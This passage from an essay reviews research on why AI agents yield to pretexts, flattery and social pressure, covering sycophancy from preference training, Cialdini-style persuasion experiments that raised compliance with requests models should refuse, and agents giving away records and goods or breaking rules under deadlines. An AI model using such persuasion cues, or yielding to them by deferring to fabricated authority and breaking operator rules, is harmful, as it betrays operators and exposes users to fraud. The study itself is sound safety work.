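Missing context does not seem to be the whole cause. If it were, agents with a contact list, a search tool and access to records should use them to check unlikely stories, and the documented cases show little sign of this. Claudius could have checked the fake office vote with one Slack message. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had email, a chat service and an owner they could have asked, but they still did most of what strangers requested. They handed over 124 email records and refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer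 their configuration files. Often the stranger gave no reason for the request, so there was no story for the agents to believe.

Schneier and Raghavan's reply is that having a tool is different from having the reflex to use it. A clerk phones the regional office only because something has already struck her as odd. On this view, the agents could have checked, but nothing prompted them to stop and do so.

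Experiments on conflicting instructions offer some support for this explanation. Laddha and colleagues searched for replies in which a model mentioned that two instructions contradicted each other or hedged its choice between them. They found this in at most 2.92% of the replies they searched, whether or not the model reasoned at length before answering. The search relied on keywords and covered only replies that followed one of the instructions, so it would have missed a model that stopped and did nothing. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found more variation among six models from 2024, with the share of replies that acknowledged a conflict ranging from 0.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 70B.

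A model that notices a problem may still comply. When GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict between instructions, it followed the lower-ranking one in under 1% of cases, but the smaller Llama model did so half the time. In the newsroom, the agents recognised that the minutes were forged and still gave everything away without waiting for confirmation. A clerk's reflex to check is useful only if she keeps the till shut until the office calls back, and many employers ensure this by giving her no way to open it alone.

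The reply defends the argument but changes it. The original claim was that models lack information that people have, which an operator could supply. A missing reflex is a missing habit, and a model's habits come largely from its training. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that the causes are mixed. They call overconfidence and eagerness to please "training choices", describe the lack of an interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency, and say that resistance to prompt injection will need fundamental advances. They also admit that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

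The differences between models suggest that training matters a good deal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompts and users over format and style. Individual models followed the system prompt in between 10% and 96% of conflicts. All eight read their input as one sequence of tokens, so that design cannot explain the differences. However, training cannot enable a model to know whether a user who claims to be the regional manager is telling the truth. The model needs evidence from outside the conversation, and it needs to refuse to act until it has that evidence.

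## Second explanation: models are trained to please

Developers train assistants above all to be helpful, and Anthropic suspects that this is why persuasive customers did so well in its shop. The company writes that its agents ignored market principles and made decisions more like "a friend who just wants to be nice". On this explanation, models become gullible because people who rate replies tend to like warmth and agreement, and training on those ratings produces an assistant that rarely questions what it is told.

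Anthropic's attempt to add a strict manager gives the idea some support. The manager, Seymour Cash, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. After it took over, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. The two agents ran on the same model, so Seymour's orders to be strict were working against the same training. Anthropic only suspects that this training is the cause, and it never ran the shop with a differently trained model for comparison.

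### How preference training works

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the network to imitate a large set of good example replies. Preference training comes next. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives every reply a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

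P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The developers then train the assistant to give higher-scoring replies, but subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal solution, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore increases the effect of any difference in score. Many developers now use the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains the assistant directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

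Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that the regional office has approved her late refund. The assistant could reply with a warm yes or a polite request for proof. If raters prefer the yes in 60% of such pairs, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a yes by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. A model that was equally likely to give either reply before training would then say yes about 98% of the time.

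The raters preferred the yes only mildly. At β = 1 the trained model would match their split and say yes 60% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it would say yes almost every time. These figures come from an idealised calculation, which assumes that there are only two possible replies, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training runs all the way to the optimum. The result also depends on how often the model said yes before training. The same factor of 58 would take a model from saying yes 5% of the time to about 75%, but a model that said yes once in 10,000 conversations would still do so in fewer than one in a hundred.

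### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of sycophancy in deployed assistants, tested five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, it often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

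To find out why, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won, although raters favoured truthful replies too. No single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can greatly amplify small preferences. If raters in the refund example preferred yes 56% of the time instead of 60%, the trained model would still say yes about 92% of the time.

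The same researchers tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the agreeing reply more often as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's misconceptions and could not look anything up, so many of them may have found the wrong reply convincing. Some of the apparent preference for flattery could therefore come from a failure to check facts.

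Optimising against this reward model during Claude 2's training increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that, under light optimisation, training increases agreement with a false belief if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections, and reduces it if they score lower. Under heavier optimisation, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase agreement.

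They then took messages in which a user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correcting replies scored higher on most messages, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%. When they sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those messages and fell on the others. A model trained on this reward would therefore be too agreeable about some things and not others.

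Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, since that person is likely to hold the mistaken belief. A customer trying to get a refund would be an even less reliable judge.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after giving users' ratings a bigger role in training. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

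Before the release, some testers said the model seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in trials comparing the two versions. Users' preference for agreement thus affected both the training and the decision to release.

This is unusually good evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model more sycophantic, because the company identified the change and saw the result within days. However, it was not a controlled experiment, and it concerns flattery and validation. A model that praises a bad business plan will not necessarily believe a stranger who claims to work for head office.

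### Before and after post-training

An ideal test would put one model in charge of the same shop before and after its developers trained it to please, and tell both versions the same false stories. The studies that follow models through training have instead used quiz questions, opinions and personal dilemmas, though some of their conditions come close to a pretext.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, including a base model (one that has had only pre-training) from each. Before a multiple-choice question, they inserted a sentence in which someone vouched for a wrong answer, and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. A professor's claim influenced every base model more than a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons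 between two ways of stating a claim, the same one had more influence on both the base model and its finished descendant.

Fabricated authority therefore has some effect on a model before anyone has trained it to please, and post-training can make the effect much stronger. In the base models, a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer roughly tripled the odds that the model would choose it, compared with a sentence that merely mentioned the answer. After post-training, the endorsement multiplied those odds by between 7 and 55 in three model families. In the Llama family, post-training left the effect about the same.

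Yao and colleagues got a different result when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user only expressed doubt, base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often. If the user suggested a different answer, post-trained models adopted it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question. Most of these models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. A listener who treated the objection as evidence would need more of it to abandon a firm belief, so Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance. We would expect this from models that had learned to give in to the user, although the main experiments used small models that answered with a single letter.

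The raters may not be responsible for this sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, and by an average of 4.2 points. One model, Tülu 3, gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it firmer. The models also saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training.

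One of these tests, the most relevant to sob stories, used requests for personal advice. It scored separately whether a reply validated the user's feelings and whether it accepted the user's premise without challenge. Validation rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three models. Acceptance of the premise was already high in the base models and changed little in most of them. If the same holds for invented stories of hardship, post-training makes models more sympathetic, but base models already tend to accept such stories as true.

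The two studies report conflicting results for base models. In Yang and colleagues' factual test, base models abandoned 59 to 78% of their correct answers when challenged, a higher rate than the same models showed after supervised fine-tuning. SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% after an intermediate stage of training, then rose to 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The challenges probably account for much of the difference between the studies. Yao and colleagues' user offered no argument, whereas Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to claims of credibility, reasons and citations. A base model could keep its answer when a user simply denies it, yet abandon it in response to a persuasive text.

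These results cast more doubt on the idea that raters are to blame than on the idea that training teaches models to please. A model can also learn to be agreeable by imitating agreeable replies among the examples developers choose for fine-tuning. Leading models from other companies, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may therefore have influenced their three models indirectly, and that they cannot measure how much.

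### Turning the tendency up and down

If eagerness to please makes models accept falsehoods, reducing it should make them accept fewer. Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's activations that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model replied to 20 messages based on plausible but mistaken beliefs. Another model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Subtracting the pattern lowered the average score from 27 to 16 in OLMo 3, from 23 to 17 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 16 in Tülu 3. Because there were so few messages, only OLMo 3's drop is clearly larger than chance would produce. Adding the pattern roughly doubled the other two models' scores but barely changed OLMo 3's.

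Turning down sycophancy helped somewhat, but it did not bring any of the scores close to zero. This may be because sycophancy has several components, and suppressing one could leave the others intact. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies were so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activations separated the three kinds perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards.

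*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment in the other direction, in which models were trained on replies rewritten to express more empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a close friend. The rewriting was meant to leave every fact unchanged, but the models still became less reliable and more sycophantic, so the friendly manner itself seems to be the cause. This is the most direct support for Anthropic's remark about the friend, although the experiment did not put the warmer models in charge of money.

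The argument that people reward this behaviour because they like it also has a gap. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the replies. In most of these experiments, another language model judges whether a reply is sycophantic.

### False claims from a doctor

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) varied the story more systematically than the other studies. The researchers wrote a plausible false claim about each of 500 medical questions. The user making the claim was a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician, and cited no evidence, one invented article or an invented expert consensus. The claim came either with the question or after the model had answered correctly, and in half the trials the system prompt contained the right answer. The researchers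 ran every combination ten times on each of five open-weight models, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

The models gave in to 2.5% of false claims that came with the question and 7.0% of those that challenged an answer they had already given. This fits the view that they have learned to yield to dissatisfied users. Putting the right answer in the system prompt lowered the 7.0% rate only to 6.3%, so a lack of information alone does not explain why the models gave in.

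Other results are harder to explain by eagerness to please. Challenges from users who claimed to be physicians succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for laypeople, though a layperson can be just as dissatisfied with an answer. The models were evidently responding to claimed expertise too, but not consistently, since medical students persuaded them more often than nurses did. Invented evidence made false claims more successful when it came with the question, but less successful when it came in a later challenge, where the rate fell from 8.7% with no evidence to 5.7% with an invented consensus. Eagerness to please would not explain why the models accepted a challenge less often when the user supplied a source.

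Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning that two of the models wrote before answering. These models spent 24% of their sentences assessing the user's claim and evidence when the invented source came in a later challenge, compared with 18% when it came with the question. A false citation seems to have attracted more scrutiny when it arrived on its own. The models gave in most when they re-examined their own earlier answer instead. In challenges where this took up more than 40% of the reasoning, they gave in about 77% of the time. This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

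The five models also differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.4% of challenges and a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 14.1%, although developers had trained both as assistants. Post-training does not have to produce a model that gives in easily. (GPT-OSS-120B also served as the judge, including of its own replies, but its verdicts agreed closely with those of a physician and one of the researchers.)

### Why some refusals hold

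A general eagerness to please should weaken every refusal, but models still refuse some requests firmly, no matter how sad the story is. For example, the agent that gave away a tungsten cube refused the same employees' orders for sensitive items.

Defenders of the explanation reply that developers trained models specifically to make those refusals. Sharma and colleagues report that Claude 2's reward model learned what counts as helpful from human raters and what counts as harmless from separate judgements made by an AI. Preference training makes whichever reply the judges prefer more likely. If they prefer a refusal in 60% of pairs, a model that starts with even odds of saying yes ends up with a less than 2% chance of doing so, by the same calculation that earlier gave 98%. Developers put much effort into training models to refuse dangerous requests, and presumably much less into training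 them on what to charge for a tungsten cube.

This fits the pattern in the shop, but it is hard to test. Companies rarely publish their training data, so a defender can attribute any refusal to specific training and any concession to the lack of it. Some refusals also seem too specific to have been trained for. Claudius at first refused to order a PlayStation under any conditions, and Llama 3.3 70B protected customers' accounts while abandoning nearly all its correct answers. Anthropic also reduced Claudius's unwise discounts by improving its prompts, without retraining the model.

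A fairer test would train two copies of a model to refuse dangerous requests, and train only one of them to also refuse refunds that customers are not owed. Testers would then give both copies sob stories about refunds and about a request that neither was trained on, such as waiving a late fee. If specific training explains the refusals, the copy trained on refunds should refuse more of the refund requests than the other copy, but no more of the late-fee requests.

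## Third explanation: models learned human responses to social pressure

The base models that Yao and colleagues tested must have learned from text alone that people tend to believe professors. More generally, the third explanation is that models give way to experts, flatterers and relatives because the people in their training text do.

The Wharton researchers have made the main case for this view. One of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, wrote *Influence*, which sets out the seven principles of persuasion that the group tested on models.

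### Why human text might be enough

Writing of every kind shows people deferring to experts, returning favours, keeping to what they have agreed and going easier on their own relatives. To predict such text well, a network must learn how a reply depends on who is asking. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models pick up these responses as they learn language, and that raters then strengthen them by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. A model would not need feelings to behave in this humanlike way. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) call this the most plausible account in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

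This explanation overlaps with the second, since raters play a role in both. But it predicts more specifically that models will respond to the same cues that sway people, and that they will have picked up some human habits no rater would think to reward.

There is some evidence of such habits. Psychologists have found that leaders of small groups say "we" more and "I" less than the other members. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models work on a task in pairs, playing roles of unequal status such as principal and teacher. Four of the six showed the same pattern. Words like "I" and "my" made up 2.3% of GPT-4.1's words when it played the junior role and 1.7% when it played the senior one. Raters seem to have little reason to reward this difference, so the models probably learned it from text.

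Another example comes from Meincke and Shapiro, who say in Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that a model is more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. They gave no figures for the comparison. This explanation would predict the difference, because human writing is full of people following other people and contains very little about anyone following AIs.

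### The two Wharton experiments

In the first study, published in July 2025, researchers held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They made two requests that the model was supposed to refuse, a harmless one to insult the user and one for restricted information. The model complied in 33.4% of conversations without persuasion and 72.1% with it.

Each persuasive message had a matched control. To test the effect of authority, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. The control was needed to tell whether the expert's standing made the difference or whether any message mentioning a promise would have worked as well.

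The second study appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026 and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. Meincke and colleagues chose six requests, all of one kind, that the models should refuse. They ran every combination of three models, six requests, seven principles and two versions of the message 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance was 35.3% with the control messages and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and in 19 of them the rise was larger than chance would explain.

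Newer models often give partial answers, so the researchers had another language model score each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that withheld key details, or a full answer. Human raters checked 70 conversations and largely agreed with its scores. The compliance rates count both partial and full answers, so the 51.3% may include conversations that gave the user nothing they could act on.

The researchers had also piloted a larger set of requests and kept only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This was sensible, because persuasion can't show an effect on a request that always gets the same response. But the 16-point rise therefore applies to borderline requests, and is weak evidence about requests that models refuse every time.

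The table gives compliance rates for each principle, first with the control message and then with the persuasive one. The GPT-4o mini figures cover only the insult request.

| Principle | Cue in the message | GPT-4o mini | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert makes or backs the request | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a smaller request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
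| Liking | The user praises the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Others already do it | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The person asking is family, or feels like it | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking commitment as the strongest principle and liking as one of the weakest, because the size of an effect varied a good deal with how they worded the message.

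The control messages show how much wording matters. In the second study, compliance with the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, a larger difference than any principle produced. In the first study's social-proof control, the user said that only 8% of language models had agreed to insult him, yet GPT-4o mini insulted him 90% of the time. A person who follows the crowd would have taken the 8% as a reason to refuse. The user had also said that the insult was for a study and that he did not mind, which may have mattered much more than the 8% figure.

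Leaving out commitment would also lower the second study's mean rise from 16 points to about 12. Individual increases can be much larger. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one of the requests 6% of the time when an unfamiliar woman asked and 66% of the time when "your sister" asked.

### Whose sister?

That prompt told the model to imagine being a student and described the student's sister coming up and asking. It did not claim that the user was the model's sister. The example that the researchers published for authority is similar. A famous scientist and a stranger are standing nearby, and the versions differ only in which of them asks.

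A real student would probably be more willing to help her sister than a stranger. A model that predicts people well would therefore portray the student as more helpful when her sister asks, even if it had no false beliefs about the user. This still matters for safety, because the model would have given away something it should have withheld. But it would not have been deceived in the way the shop's agent is when it refunds a kettle because it mistakes a customer for the regional manager.

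Defenders of the parahuman view could reply that the assistant is also a character. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model writes the assistant's lines much as it writes any other character's, whatever makes the student more obliging could also make the assistant more obliging. This is plausible, but the staged scenes cannot show it because they rely on the student's relationship with a sister, which the assistant doesn't have.

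The insult request in the first study is better evidence here, because the user spoke to GPT-4o mini directly. The claim that a famous developer had vouched for the request was an ordinary case of fabricated authority, and it raised compliance from 32% to 72%. Telling the model that it felt like family raised compliance from 2% to 47%. But the stakes were very low. A user who asks to be called a jerk and says it's fine has given the model a fairly good reason to do it, and nobody loses money if it complies.

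The commitment results may not need a social explanation. People who have agreed to a small favour often agree to a larger one because they want to be consistent. In the persuasive version, the model had already answered an easier, related request earlier in the conversation. A text predictor tends to continue a pattern of answering, whether or not it has learned anything about keeping commitments. The control had no earlier exchange, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Adding a control in which the conversation quotes somebody else answering the easier request would help.

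### Where models and people differ

The Wharton researchers did not test their requests on people. Cialdini's principles rest on decades of experiments with people, but those experiments used other requests in other settings. We can therefore compare the direction of the effects in models and people, but not their size. Even such comparisons can mislead, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. When they made small changes in wording that greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers differed from people's. This was true even of a model trained specifically on people's responses in psychology experiments. Models that respond as people do on a familiar test may therefore not do so on a new one.

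The door-in-the-face technique, which the Wharton group left out, makes a good test. Someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for what they wanted all along. In the original field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tried the technique on nine models. The smaller request was for a one-line negative opinion about some class of institutions. The larger one was to rank the whole class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

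The technique made four Anthropic models more willing to comply. One of them, Claude Opus 5, answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when Jordan asked directly. But compliance fell by 16 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5 in GPT-5.6 Sol and 23 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. So none of the three models that had yielded to all seven of Cialdini's principles reliably yielded to this technique, although it is among the best-documented ways to influence people.

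The models did show part of the human pattern. In people, the technique works only if the second request is a scaled-back version of the first. All nine models were more willing after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated, though in some the difference was tiny. The models differed in how they reacted to having just refused anything. Refusing an unrelated request made Opus 5 more willing to answer the next question and made Haiku 4.5 much less willing. These results come from a single type of question, and when Jordan used requests from public safety tests instead, the technique didn't help with any of the models.

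Meincke and Shapiro have an explanation for cases in which persuasion backfires. They told Dolan that newer models which notice a tactic "rebel against it", as people do, and that the team had to disguise the time pressure in its messages to avoid this. That may be true of their own tests, where a model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user was buttering it up. It doesn't obviously explain Jordan's results. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned persuasion, including those from the models on which the technique backfired. (The models could still have noticed without mentioning it.)

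Models resemble people even less in professional settings. In Wang (2026), *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, models played an auditor who had estimated how much a company should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. Someone then called the estimate too high or too low without giving evidence. In classic experiments, human auditors gave way to their superiors and, within limits, to clients, but peer pressure did not change their judgement.

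The models gave way to superiors too. Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, and a challenge from the partner in charge shifted the average estimate in nine of them. Challenges from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm each shifted it in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When he pushed for the client's preferred figure, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not move towards it in any trial.

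Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the finance chief hint at a job. The models revised their estimates less after these hints, even though the hints should have increased the pressure, and they often described the offer as a threat to their independence. Praise may partly explain this, because both hints complimented the model's work, and an earlier message that only approved of its work had also made it revise less. Wang had no human participants, so the comparison is with people doing other tasks in older studies. Recent findings on auditors are mixed.

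The parahuman view is useful only if it predicts which cues will make a model give in. Cialdini's principles provide such predictions, which is why Jordan's mixed results count against the simple version of the view. One could reply that human writing also contains codes of ethics, audit manuals and stories about people who turned down bribes, and that models may have learned from these how an auditor is supposed to behave. But if both giving in and standing firm count as learned from human text, the view fits every result and so can't predict any.

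### Obedience

In Stanley Milgram's experiments, the best-known on obedience, people gave what they thought were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. According to *PAVE* (2026), researchers re-enacted the experiments in 2023 with GPT-3 and GPT-4 as the participants, and the models gave increasingly strong shocks, as people had. This is weak evidence for a learned social response, because many textbooks describe the experiments and the models may have been reproducing the published results.

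*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar material. The study gave 20 models medical decisions in which an instruction, such as to skip a follow-up visit that a doctor had recommended, conflicted with patient safety. It added pressures modelled on Milgram's, including an order from a superior, a threat and an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Across 10 million answers, an order from a superior had the largest effect, raising the share of harmful choices from 14.3% to 16.0% when there was no safety reminder.

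So the superior's order had a real but small effect. Most of the harmful choices would have happened without it, because the models often followed an unsafe instruction that came with no pressure. A general tendency to follow instructions would explain that better than a special respect for rank. Omar and colleagues did not give the same cases to clinicians, so nobody knows whether they would have responded more strongly to the order.

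Other studies also found weak effects of rank. Vijjini and colleagues had one model make an improper request of another, and the second complied 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the first played the senior role. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied who backed a stated norm, from a few people who had mentioned it casually to top executives. Eight models conformed 80 to 88% of the time at every level, and more authority did not produce more conformity. Rates this high left little room for an increase, but a person would surely treat a norm backed by top executives differently from a casual remark.

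### Urgency, feelings and fines

Neither Wharton study tested a sob story like the kettle customer's, because pity is not one of Cialdini's seven principles. Of those principles, liking and unity are the closest emotional appeals, and scarcity covers urgency.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how agents respond to urgency when following a rule is expensive. Twelve models advised a company's staff on purchases. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers certified under it cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt described the regulation without telling anyone to follow it, and added that a small fine was unlikely, a user with a deadline got almost any model to break the rule. No model recommended a certified supplier more than 9% of the time.

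Some models rarely followed the rule even in the same condition without a deadline, where Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B shows the deadline's effect more clearly, since its rate fell from at least 84% to 9% when a deadline was added. The same model still chose a certified supplier 67% of the time when a user bluntly claimed the right to override the regulation. Okamoto and colleagues think that models treat a blunt claim of authority as a challenge but treat a deadline as a fact about the situation.

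However, the certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver and the others took two or three, so the deadline also gave the buyer a practical reason to choose the others, whether or not she felt any pressure. A test of urgency as an emotional appeal would need suppliers who all deliver equally fast.

The same experiment reproduced a well-known human reaction to fines. A study of daycare centres found that parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. When the system prompt stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. It did so only 34% of the time when the prompt added that a small fine was possible but unlikely, and 100% of the time when the fine was large and likely. Simple cost-cutting cannot explain this,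 because breaking the rule was cheapest when there was no fine. The model may have learned from human text to treat a fine as a price. It may also have taken the remark about weak enforcement as a hint that the company did not much care about the rule.

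## Are models easier to deceive than people?

The models failed in the shop and the newsroom, but real employees might not have done much better. People have obeyed far worse orders from strangers on the telephone. Critics usually compare the models with a sensible employee they have imagined, not with real people.

Anyone who reads the transcript of a successful trick already knows it contains a lie, so the right answer looks obvious. The target does not know this, and people tend to overestimate how well they would cope. Milgram asked a group of psychiatrists how many participants in his obedience experiment would go on to the strongest shock. They expected about one in a thousand, but in the best-known version 26 of 40 did.

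The sceptic argues that if psychiatrists can be that wrong about people, we should not trust our feeling that no clerk would have cut every price to zero because of an invented rule. The sceptic adds that models look more gullible than people partly because their failures leave a complete written record, whereas a clerk who gives a mistaken refund usually leaves only a receipt.

### A voice on the telephone

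A hospital experiment is the closest human parallel to the customer who claims to be the regional manager. *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling and colleagues, 1966) describes how a man phoned 22 nurses on their wards. He gave the name of a doctor they did not know and told each nurse to give a patient twice the maximum daily dose printed on the box. Hospital rules did not allow doctors to order drugs by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set off to give the capsules, which were in fact harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

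Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, using a drug that nurses knew well and letting them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Hospitals may have changed in the eleven years between the studies, and both samples were small. Still, much the same false order worked on 95% of the first group and 11% of the second, so there is no single human success rate to compare a model with. The drop also supports Schneier and Raghavan, since the second group had the kind of context they say protects people.

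Milgram's experiment is weaker evidence here because the authority in it was not fabricated. His participants were wrong about the shocks, but the man giving the orders did speak for the laboratory. When he gave orders by telephone instead of in the room, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end.

The hoax calls to fast-food restaurants, which Schneier and Raghavan mention themselves, used fabricated authority. About 70 such calls were reported in some 30 US states over roughly a decade. In Kentucky in 2004, a caller posing as a police officer got an assistant manager to strip-search a teenage employee, and the abuse lasted about three hours. The caller claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part and the assistant manager finally phoned the manager, who had been asleep.

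She could have made that call at the start, so people evidently also fail to check when checking would be easy. But nobody knows how many managers hung up on the caller, so we cannot estimate from the 70 cases how often an ordinary manager would have obeyed.

### Phishing and reported fraud

In a phishing test, an employer sends its own staff a fake malicious email and can calculate the success rate because it knows how many people received the message. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through ten such tests over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, more than half had clicked on at least one link.

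The same workforce therefore looks careful or gullible depending on the email. Clicking a link also does the employee no immediate harm, and someone who clicks might still refuse to send money.

People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their money to protect it. The FTC told Congress that it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with total losses of $15.9 billion. More than a million of the reports were about imposters.

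According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five people who reported an imposter said they had lost no money, and the median loss among the rest was $700. If about 200,000 people lost $3.5 billion between them, the average loss was around $17,500, so a minority of victims must have lost very large sums.

The one-in-five share of people who paid can't be compared directly with the attack success rates that He and colleagues found when they ran simulated scams on agents. Those rates ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% across models on the Chinese-language tasks, and from 38.8% to 94.4% on the English ones. The figure for people is based on reported scams, so it leaves out most people who delete a scam text, as well as victims who have not yet noticed the fraud or are ashamed of it.

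The simulated attacker was also harder to resist than a text message from a fake bank. It adapted its approach over a long conversation and often knew a lot about the user. In a quarter of the tasks, accomplices had taken over the channels the agent might use to check the attacker's story, and they confirmed it. A person might well pay too if she called her sister's number and a voice confirmed the emergency.

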